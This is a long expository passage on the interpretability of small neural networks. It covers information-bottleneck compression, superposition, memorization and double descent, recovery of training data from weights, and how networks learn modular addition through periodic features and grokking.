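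Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked these quantities during training in small networks. Each network sorted the 4,096 possible combinations of 12 binary inputs into two categories. It had up to seven layers of tanh units, with 2 to 12 units per layer. To count patterns, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

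Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training has two phases: a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the label, and a much longer compression phase, in which they lose information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. They also believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

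Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replied that the compression depended on the activation function. A tanh unit saturates, meaning its output flattens out near −1 and 1 for large sums. As the weights grow during training, more activations fall in the two outermost bins.

A single unit with four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, is enough to reproduce the effect. The table uses bins of the original width:

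| Incoming weight | Tanh outputs | Estimated bits | ReLU outputs | Estimated bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.20, −0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 2 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1.00, −1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1 | 0, 0, 5, 10 | 1.5 |

The estimated information for the tanh unit rises and then falls, as in the two phases, but the true information is always 2 bits because the unit gives four different outputs at every weight. The estimate for the ReLU unit rises and does not fall.

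Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with ReLU or linear units. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes in its summary of the dispute that the ReLU networks still generalized well. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression in tanh networks with ordinary gradient descent. This method uses all the examples at each step, so random sampling of examples can't be the cause of the compression.

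"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. This partly fits the theory's idea of compression, but it happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input could keep rising.

The debate then turned to how compression was measured. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, reported compression using estimators that adapt to the activations instead of using fixed bins. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, which used a different estimator, found that compression was more prominent on training data than on new data. Common early-stopping rules usually took effect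 before compression or just as it began, so compression might be connected with overfitting.

Without rounding or noise, the information that a typical tanh layer keeps about the input either never changes or is infinite. For Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's inputs, it stays at 12 bits as long as no two inputs produce exactly the same activation pattern. A fall in any of these estimates therefore shows that the patterns have moved closer together, which is a geometric change like neural collapse.

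Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. The number of possible patterns is then finite, but it doubles with every unit, so they measured only small layers. They estimate that 10,000 examples are enough for about ten units. In larger layers, nearly every example has its own pattern, and the measured value depends mostly on the number of examples.

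One study trained 375 networks on four data sets. In most experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its highest value. One network, which classified 96.8% of handwritten digits correctly, ended with only slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits. Its last hidden layer probably had about one on/off pattern per digit. So hidden layers can lose nearly all information about the input except the label, even without fixed bins or tanh units.

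In the networks that Nothnagel and Geiger show in detail, the information was highest in the first pass through the data, because random starting weights already give different inputs different on/off patterns. There was no early rise followed by a separate compression phase, so these results do not restore the original theory.

Compression did not reliably go with better generalization either. Nothnagel and Geiger compared networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, separately for 19 combinations of data set, design and layer. In 12 of these, the networks that kept more information about the input were significantly more accurate on new examples. In four they were significantly less accurate, and in three there was no clear relationship. One reason is that a layer can lose differences between categories, which the network needs to classify correctly, as well as differences within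 categories, which it doesn't need.

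## Storing more features than units, and storing examples when data are few

A classifier's hidden layer can discard anything it does not need to tell the categories apart. Other tasks require a hidden layer to keep as much information about the input as possible, and the layer may then store more features than it has units. This is called superposition, and it works best when the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in networks small enough to draw.

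Their basic network receives a list of feature values, x, passes it through a smaller hidden layer, h, and has to reproduce the list:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden units have no activation function. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. The output layer uses the transpose of the same weights (Wᵀ) and adds a bias for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′.

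### Two features in one unit

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through the smallest case, with two on/off features and one hidden unit. The unit computes h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Features on | h | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 |
| First | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second | −1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2p². A network that stored only the first feature and always output 0 for the second would have an error of p. Sharing the unit is therefore better when p is below ½. At p = 0.05 the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. (Guessing the second feature's average instead of 0 makes the rival slightly better and moves the break-even point to ⅓.)

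The ReLU is essential here because a weighted sum of h and a constant can explain only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A linear regression on the activation pattern would therefore understate what the layer stores. A yes-or-no probe with a threshold of 0.5 would do much better, because it would be wrong only when both features are on.

### Five features in two units

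Two hidden units can hold five features if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Suppose that only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1:

| Feature | Direction (unit 1, unit 2) | Weighted sum | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 |
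| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 |

The unwanted sums for features 2 to 5 are called interference. The ReLU alone removes the negative ones, and the negative bias removes the two positive ones. The bias also shrinks the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. Making every direction 1.2 times as long and lowering the bias to −0.45 would restore that output to 1, but a feature with a value of 0.5 would then come out as only 0.28. Training produces a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and direction lengths that compensate for it.

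The code can fail when several features are on at once. If features 1 and 3 are both 1, the activation pattern is (0.19, 0.59), which points in the direction of feature 2. With the bias of −0.31, the network outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is off, and 0 for the two features that are on. Elhage and colleagues obtained the regular pentagon when each feature was on in 5% of inputs. At that rate, 20% of inputs have exactly one feature on and only about 2% have two or more, so these failures add little to the average error.

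### When superposition pays

Storing another feature lowers the error on inputs that contain it, but interference raises the error on other features. In a linear network, the interference always raises the error by at least as much as storing the extra feature lowers it, so the best solution stores only as many features as there are units. This matches principal component analysis. The ReLU network does the same when its features are dense. With five features of different importance and two units, it stores the two most important features at right angles and does not store the other three. As the features become sparser, interference occurs less often, and the network stores more of them.

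Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one unit, varying how sparse the features were and how much the second one counted towards the error. The trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, giving it the whole unit and making both features share it. A similar jump occurs in the pentagon. If one of its five features becomes rarer, its neighbours move towards it until the network drops it and arranges the other four as two pairs of opposite directions.

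The share of a dimension that a feature gets is its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For a pentagon with directions of length 1, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five values of D add up to 2, the number of hidden units. The total can never exceed that number.

With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the features clustered at a few values of D, including ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons. The researchers suspect that these regular shapes are at least partly peculiar to their model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, other error measures and correlated features lead to different shapes.

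### Why units respond to unrelated things

In the pentagon, the first hidden unit has a nonzero weight from every feature, so its activation alone does not identify any of them. Features that share a unit need not be related, because features that rarely occur together interfere least when they share. The trained networks tended to represent features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and to place features that often occurred together at right angles where possible. A unit in a larger network might respond to both cat ears and car wheels for this reason.

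However, rotating the whole pentagon changes every hidden unit's weights without changing any output, so the units in this network are not special directions. To tie the features to units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five hidden units. Units tended to respond to one feature each when the features were common, but more units responded to several when the features were rare. Some networks had both kinds of unit. The published examples are the best of 1,000 networks for each setting.

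Units can respond to more than one feature without superposition. In the earlier example, two graded units encoded a red or blue square or circle. Going from blue to red changes their activations by (1, 1), and going from circle to square changes them by (1, −1). Both units respond to both properties, but the two directions are at right angles, so the properties don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes networks that had enough units to give each feature its own, but where random starting weights still led several features to share a unit. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in ordinary trained networks comes from each cause.

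### Storing features and computing with them

Theory now gives fairly precise limits on how many features a layer can store, and they depend on how the features are read out. If at most k features are on at once, reading them out with one fixed set of weighted sums that works for every such input requires a number of units that grows nearly as k². Searching for the sparsest explanation of each activation pattern requires a number that grows only in proportion to k. In both cases, the total number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of units. These results concern weights that someone could design, and they do not guarantee that training will find such weights.

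Computing new features is harder than storing existing ones. For certain families of tasks, such as computing many chosen combinations of the form "both A and B", the number of outputs a fixed-depth network can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width.

It is less clear when trained networks compute in superposition. One group trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network's error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so the group concluded that it computed more functions than it had units. A later study traced this advantage to the set-up, which had mixed the features into one another's targets, and showed that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

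A third study changed the error measure. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it spread the error over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features.

### Too few examples to learn the features

All the toy networks above had an unlimited supply of training examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on limited data, mostly with two hidden units. Their data had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, so an average example contained ten features. They scaled every example to length 1.

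With few examples, the directions of the features formed a messy cloud, but the activation patterns of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The hidden layer had stored examples the way it would otherwise store features. One can call the property of being a particular training example an "example feature", in contrast to the general features from which all examples are made.

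The polygon makes sense because example features are as sparse as possible. Each training input is exactly one training example. Two examples also have only about a 1% chance of sharing any general feature, so almost all pairs in a small set are at right angles in the input. The network can therefore store the examples the same way as the pentagon's features, using a negative bias to remove interference from the nearest neighbour. Every example has the same length, so the bias can be exactly right for all of them.

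This would work for any number of examples at right angles if the weights could be arbitrarily precise. But with more corners, neighbours overlap more, and the patterns must be longer to keep a difference of 1 between the right example and its neighbours. For n examples, the required length is 1/√(1 − cos(360°/n)):

| Training examples | Overlap between neighbours | Length of each pattern |
|---|---|---|
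| 5 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.978 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 22.5 |

In the trained networks, the lengths peaked at around 30 examples. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which may be why the lengths did not keep growing.

The dimensionality measure can also be applied to examples, using their activation patterns in place of feature directions. When n examples form a regular polygon, each has a dimensionality of 2/n, which is 0.4 for five examples and 0.2 for ten. Examples in the small data sets followed this rule, while the dimensionality of the general features stayed low.

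With several thousand examples, the situation reversed. Five general features formed a pentagon, and the examples no longer had positions of their own. Most examples contained at most one of the five features, so their patterns fell along the lines from the pentagon's center to its corners. Even with this much data, the network mostly did not represent the other 9,995 features, so what it learned was general only in a relative sense.

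### Double descent

Between these two regimes, the error on new examples rose before it fell again. This is a case of double descent, in which this error falls, rises and then falls again as a network or its training set grows. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that Belkin and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2019, but Opper's work described it at least three decades earlier. Double descent also occurs in linear models, so it does not depend on hidden layers.

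The usual version of double descent varies the number of weights. When a linear model has just enough weights to fit its training data exactly, only one setting of them does so, and it must fit the noise too. With more weights, infinitely many settings fit, and training can find one that makes smaller errors on new data. Extra weights are therefore not always harmful. The sonar network with 24 hidden units had about 1,500 weights and biases for 104 training echoes, and it still did well on new ones.

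Henighan and colleagues found regions where adding data increased the test error and regions where adding hidden units did. They averaged over four random data sets at each size to rule out chance results. In their two-unit networks, the bump in test error was small. It peaked at about 1.01, while a network that always outputs zeros would have an error of exactly 1, because every example has a length of 1.

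### What the replications changed

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment in comments published with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features, each absent 99% of the time, and again found double descent and similar arrangements. Double descent also appeared with other error measures and with a ReLU in the hidden layer.

Adam Jermyn kept the original settings and found the same three regimes at different sizes:

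| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Middle regime begins at | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| General features appear at | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Highest test error | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences. An error of 5,000 requires outputs about 70 times as long as any correct answer, so these networks did far worse on new examples. The order of the regimes seems robust, but the thresholds do not.

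Jermyn then considered two explanations for when general features appear. The first was that storing examples stops working once weight decay prevents the weights from growing further. Stronger weight decay should then make general features appear sooner, but changing it had no visible effect. The results better fitted the second explanation, that the network needs several examples of each feature, combined with different other features, to tell it apart from the examples that contain it. With two hidden units, general features appeared once each feature had occurred roughly ten times, whether the features were common or rare. For features that are on 0.1% of the time, that means about 10,000 examples, which is between the two thresholds in the table. The match was less close in networks with more hidden units.

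A network can also store example features and general features together. Repeating one example two or three times in the training set changed nothing. But when one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example and four general features instead of five. An average general feature occurred about 30 times in this set, but it makes up only about a tenth of an example's squared length, so storing it can remove a total squared error of about 3. Storing the repeated example can remove 5.

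The middle regime turned out to result partly from how the networks were trained. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), an informal report, some of the same researchers tried a range of learning rates and found better solutions. Up to about 1,000 examples, the best networks stored single examples. Beyond that, too many examples shared features, so the best networks stored clusters of similar examples instead. These solutions had the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, above which general features did better.

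With roughly 10,000 to 500,000 examples, the original networks learned general features because training did not find the memorizing solution, even though that solution would have fitted the training data better. The amount of data therefore does not by itself determine which kind of feature a hidden layer learns.

### Random labels

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorization in a classifier. Memorizing labels only requires the network to give the right answer for each training example, while memorizing inputs means that someone could recover the examples themselves from the network.

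Training on random labels isolates the first kind, because nothing about an input predicts its label and a network can only succeed by treating each example separately. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary image classifiers can reach perfect training accuracy on random labels, though their accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.

A small network shows how little this requires of the hidden layer. Take four inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four hidden ReLU units that subtract 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the input:

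| Input | Activation pattern | First random labelling | Second random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Outgoing weights of 1, −2, 1 and 1 produce the first labelling exactly, and weights of 0, 1, −1 and −1 produce the second. Each new input activates one more unit, whose outgoing weight can correct the earlier units' error. This works for any number of different inputs and any labels, with one hidden unit per example. If the inputs are lists of numbers, a weighted sum with random weights will almost certainly place each list at a different point on a line.

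The activation patterns are the same for both labellings, so the hidden layer encodes only where each example is. Perfect training accuracy on random labels is therefore not evidence that the hidden layer has learned anything about the task, and lazy training could also produce that accuracy.

Hidden units can also store exceptions to a rule. Three neighbouring units in this network, with outgoing weights of 1, −2 and 1, add 1 to the output for a single input and nothing for any other whole number. Other units can follow a rule for the remaining inputs. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies this mixed case, in which most labels follow a rule and an adjustable fraction are random. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies a similar question for arithmetic when some answers in the training data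 are wrong.

### Recovering training examples from the weights

A classifier can generalize and still carry traces of particular training inputs. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training examples from the weights alone. Their method relies on a theorem about ReLU networks with two output categories, trained with cross-entropy in very small steps and with no biases after the first layer. Once such a network classifies its training data well enough, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach a state that satisfies

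θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of all weights, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the category of example i, and ∇Φ(xᵢ) is the rate at which the output for that example changes with each weight. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero except for examples on the margin, whose outputs are the least clear-cut.

For a network with one hidden layer, the equation has a simple meaning. The output changes with a hidden unit's incoming weights at a rate of v times the input, where v is the unit's outgoing weight, provided the unit is on. The incoming weights are therefore

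w = v Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

summed over the margin examples that turn the unit on. In other words, they are a weighted sum of training inputs.

To recover the inputs, Haim and colleagues start with random candidates and adjust them, along with their coefficients, until they satisfy the equation for θ. They first tried this on a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 20 points on a circle with alternating labels. The method recovered all 20 points with some noise.

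They then trained similar networks on 500 images, either handwritten digits labelled odd or even, or small photographs labelled animal or vehicle. The networks classified 88.0% of new digits and 77.6% of new photographs correctly, and the researchers could still recover recognizable training images from both. However, the conditions favoured recovery, because training took a million passes through the data and the first layer started with tiny weights.

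With more categories, more examples lie near a boundary between categories. Buzaglo and colleagues trained networks on 500 photographs and recovered 101 of them well from a network with ten categories, compared with 40 from a network with two.

They also found that certain amounts of weight decay made recovery easier. This is consistent with Melz's family-tree experiment, where weight decay apparently discouraged memorizing. When training with weight decay has finished, the pull of the decay on each weight exactly balances the pull of the error, so the weights are again a weighted sum of terms from the training examples, even if the network has learned a general rule.

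*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that other data sets can satisfy the same equation, so recovery may not find the real examples. For instance, if the sum for a unit contains the input (3, 1) with a coefficient of 1, replacing it with (4, 1) and (2, 1), each with a coefficient of ½, leaves the sum unchanged, as long as all three inputs have the same label and turn on the same hidden units. If the training inputs do not vary in every direction, the false examples can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

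Prior knowledge, such as the range of possible pixel values, rules out many of these alternatives. In experiments, recovery got worse when the search started with less prior knowledge. Longer training also made recovery harder, although it brings the weights closer to satisfying the equation. An attacker with access to the change in the weights during training may have more information to use. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) analyses that case for networks trained with squared error.

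None of these networks is as small as the sonar or family-tree networks. The digit network had about 1.8 million weights and biases, each giving one equation, and its 500 training images contained 392,000 pixel values, so there were more equations than unknowns. A sonar network with 12 hidden units has only 758 weights and biases. Each echo adds 61 unknowns (60 numbers and a coefficient), so the equations could determine at most about a dozen of the 104 training echoes.

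Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, tried much smaller networks in 480 training runs with 3 to 100 examples. Each example was a random point in a square, and the network had to predict the point's height from its horizontal position. The network had one hidden unit per example. Each unit responded most strongly at one horizontal position, so the researchers took that position and the network's output there as a recovered example.

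The recovery was poor. With 100 examples and ordinary training, the recovered points were off by an average of 0.74, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance under the best possible pairing. Points scattered at random over the square and paired at random would be off by only 0.67. A penalty that drew units towards the examples lowered the error at every size, but by no more than 13%. Another penalty, meant to stop units from responding to the same examples, pushed nearly all the units' preferred positions outside the square in the larger networks.

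The networks had hardly learned their examples. Always predicting the average height would give a squared error of about 0.083, and the networks trained on 100 examples without the second penalty averaged 0.087. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether hidden units specialize in single examples when a small network does memorize its data.

### From reconstruction to classification

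In the toy model, every feature is also a target, so storing as many as possible improves the network's performance. A classifier benefits only from features that help distinguish the categories. It can also represent all members of a category at one position, as in neural collapse, so it doesn't need a separate position for each example.

The geometry of overlapping directions does apply when the last hidden layer has fewer units than there are categories. With two hidden units and ten categories, the category directions can form a regular polygon with neighbours 36° apart. If a hidden pattern has length 1 and points in the correct category's direction, that category's output is 1 and its neighbours' outputs are 0.81. The highest output gives the answer, so the network does not need a bias to remove the interference. Apart from the sonar network with no hidden units, the sonar and digit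 networks had at least as many hidden units as categories, so their category directions did not need to overlap in this way.

Overlap can make a classifier easier to fool. Small changes to many inputs can add up along the overlapping directions and raise a wrong output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes tests on simple classifiers with a narrow linear layer. The most effective changes to the input closely followed the overlaps between categories. When the layer had as many units as categories, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

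The polygons of training examples, by contrast, appeared in networks trained to reproduce inputs that were sparse, nearly at right angles to one another and all of the same length. Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorizing naive and leave open whether it applies to more realistic networks. The recovery of training images from classifiers does not answer that question, because it concerns the weights. A unit's incoming weights can be a sum of many training images without the hidden layer having a separate direction for any one of them.

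## Modular addition: a small network understood almost unit by unit

A network that has memorized its training examples may still learn a general rule if training continues. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where the network must give the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. If p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the network has one output category per remainder. Each input is given as a one-hot code, which contains no information about the numbers' order or size.

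When p = 2, this task is exclusive-or. For any p, neither input alone is correlated with the answer, because for each a, every remainder occurs for exactly one b. The hidden layer therefore has to combine the two inputs.

Trained networks do modular addition with periodic features, rather than features that match the inputs or output categories. A hidden unit's incoming weights, plotted for a = 0, 1, 2 and so on, rise and fall like a cosine wave. The wave's frequency, k, is the number of complete cycles between 0 and p. Frequencies k and p − k look the same at whole numbers, so an odd p has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies.

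### How waves can add numbers

A wave of frequency k places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/p. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network can then score every possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is 1 for the right answer and less for all others. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
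|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so summing all three raises the lead to 3.5. A single frequency gives a much smaller lead when p is larger. For p = 113 the lead is about 0.0015 whichever frequency the network uses, while all 56 frequencies together raise it to 56.5.

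### How hidden units supply the waves

The score depends on a + b, but a weighted sum of a wave in a and a wave in b contains no wave in a + b. The units' activation function has to create it. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that do this for hidden units that square their weighted sums. Let A = 2πka/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves sideways. A unit with the incoming weights cos A and cos B has the activation

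(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) is useful. The unit's outgoing weights form a third wave of the same frequency over the answers c. If the phase of that wave is φ₁ + φ₂, multiplying it by cos(A + B) gives the required score, which doesn't depend on the phases, plus unwanted terms that do. Units with the same frequency but different phases therefore produce the same useful term, and the unwanted terms cancel when the output layer adds the units.

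Three units are enough to show this for k = 1. In the table, both incoming waves of a unit have the same phase (0°, 60° or 120°), and the outgoing wave has twice that phase. The columns give each unit's contribution to each answer for 3 + 5:

| Answer c | Phase 0° | Phase 60° | Phase 120° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.00 | −0.53 | 0.73 |
| **1** | **0.79** | **−0.01** | **0.39** | **1.17** |
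| 2 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −1.14 | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −1.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −1.05 |
| 5 | −0.28 | 0.01 | −0.78 | −1.05 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.00 | −1.05 | −0.26 |

The first unit favours 0, the third favours 2, and the second is nearly off. Only the total favours the right answer, and it is exactly 1.17 times the k = 1 column of the previous table.

The factor of 1.17 depends on the difference between a and b. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the network sums over all frequencies, this dependence also raises the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. With three such units for each of the three frequencies, the right answer to 3 + 5 still scores highest, at 3.75. The answers 6 (twice 3) and 3 (the remainder of twice 5) score 1.125, and the rest score −1.5. Gromov's version avoids these false peaks because its two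 inputs have separate phases.

Networks with ReLU units work in almost the same way. He et al. trained a network with p = 23 and 512 hidden ReLU units, then replaced the activation function without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, the level of random guessing, when each unit output its summed input unchanged. A ReLU's output equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value. Across units with evenly spread phases, the linear term cancels, and the absolute-value term plays the same role as the square.

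### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues first drew attention to such tasks in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to fill in the missing entries of tables for arithmetic operations. One network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking".

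Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out how one such network adds. It was a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden ReLU units, which learned addition for p = 113 from 30% of the 12,769 pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Four kinds of evidence supported their account:

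- The weights and activations were periodic. Five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) did nearly all the work.
- The weights from the hidden layer to the outputs used almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, the hidden activations followed a wave in a + b, which explained 93% to 98% of the variance.
- For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.
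- Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly raised the error, while removing everything else *lowered* it by 70%.

The most direct test of the hidden layer was to remove the ten directions from its activations. This raised the cross-entropy from nearly 0 to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). Keeping only those directions halved the original cross-entropy. So the waves in a + b can be decoded from the layer and the network uses them, while little else in the layer helps. This account leaves out 79 units that no single frequency describes well.

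With five of the 56 frequencies, all equally weighted, the right answer leads the next-best one by about 2.4, which is over a thousand times the lead from one frequency.

### What changes before the test score does

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies made no difference to its training error. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test errors hardly moved, but the hidden layer gradually changed so that the network relied more on those frequencies for the training pairs. The test error fell suddenly only after pass 9,400, while weight decay was removing what was left of the memorized solution.

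Such a measure can't predict when a network will generalize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive it from the finished network and then apply it to earlier stages of training.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured the share of the hidden layer's variance that depends only on a + b, which doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer and p = 31, and examined a 7,500-step period chosen in advance. All 20 networks kept perfect training accuracy throughout, and their training error varied by less than 8%. Test accuracy nevertheless rose from zero to over 90%, and the share typically rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden activations for the training pairs alone, reached 90% accuracy on the test pairs more than 3,000 steps before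 the network itself did. The hidden layer therefore contained the information the network needed before its own output layer made good use of it.

The share of 0.12 should be compared with 0.4 rather than 1, because even an ideal network with squaring units reaches only 0.4. In the formula for the squared sum, the four waves have sizes ½, ½, 1 and 1, so their variances are in the ratio ¼ : ¼ : 1 : 1. The wave in a + b, which determines every answer, therefore accounts for 1/2.5, or 0.4, of the variation between the ideal network's activation patterns.

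### What causes the delay

The usual explanation is that a network learns to memorize faster than it learns the rule, but memorizing needs larger weights, so weight decay gradually favours the rule. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this explanation correctly predicted two further effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples.

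The size of the starting weights matters too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) connected grokking with the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. This fits another proposed explanation, that training is lazy at first and becomes rich only later.

But weight decay isn't always necessary. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize without it or some other form of regularization, but Gromov observed grokking with ordinary gradient descent and no regularization, and Power and colleagues' million-step example used no weight decay. Both found that weight decay reduces the data or time a network needs to generalize.

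### Why training finds waves

One partial explanation for why gradient descent finds waves is that they are the best solution in a certain sense. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring units. In the networks that give right answers the largest possible lead over wrong ones for the size of their weights, every unit has a single frequency, its phases add up as in Gromov's solution, and the units together use every frequency. The theorem doesn't explain how training reaches such a network.

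*Alternating Gradient Flows* describes the path for networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first all hidden units are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant unit turns, independently of the others, towards the weights that best match the remaining error. The better the match, the faster it grows, until one unit is large enough to affect the output.
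2. The active units adjust together until the error stops falling. The error that remains becomes the target for the units that are still dormant.

The error falls in stages, as it does in linear networks. To apply the theory to modular addition, the researchers replaced the one-hot code with a more general one, in which the code for a is a fixed pattern shifted by a places. They proved that a dormant squaring unit matches the error best when its weights are waves at the pattern's strongest frequency. Six units are enough to learn each frequency. Once a group has learned the strongest, the remaining error has the same form but lacks that frequency, so the next group learns the second strongest.

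In a test with p = 20 and 18 hidden units, the pattern contained three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them one by one, in that order. In the theory, the minimum waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the strength, so halving the strength makes that minimum eight times as long.

The standard version of the task uses a one-hot code, which contains every frequency at the same strength, so the theory does not predict which frequency appears first, though it does explain why units develop waves. It also assumes that the network trains on the full table and that all units of one frequency become active together.

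### Competition between frequencies

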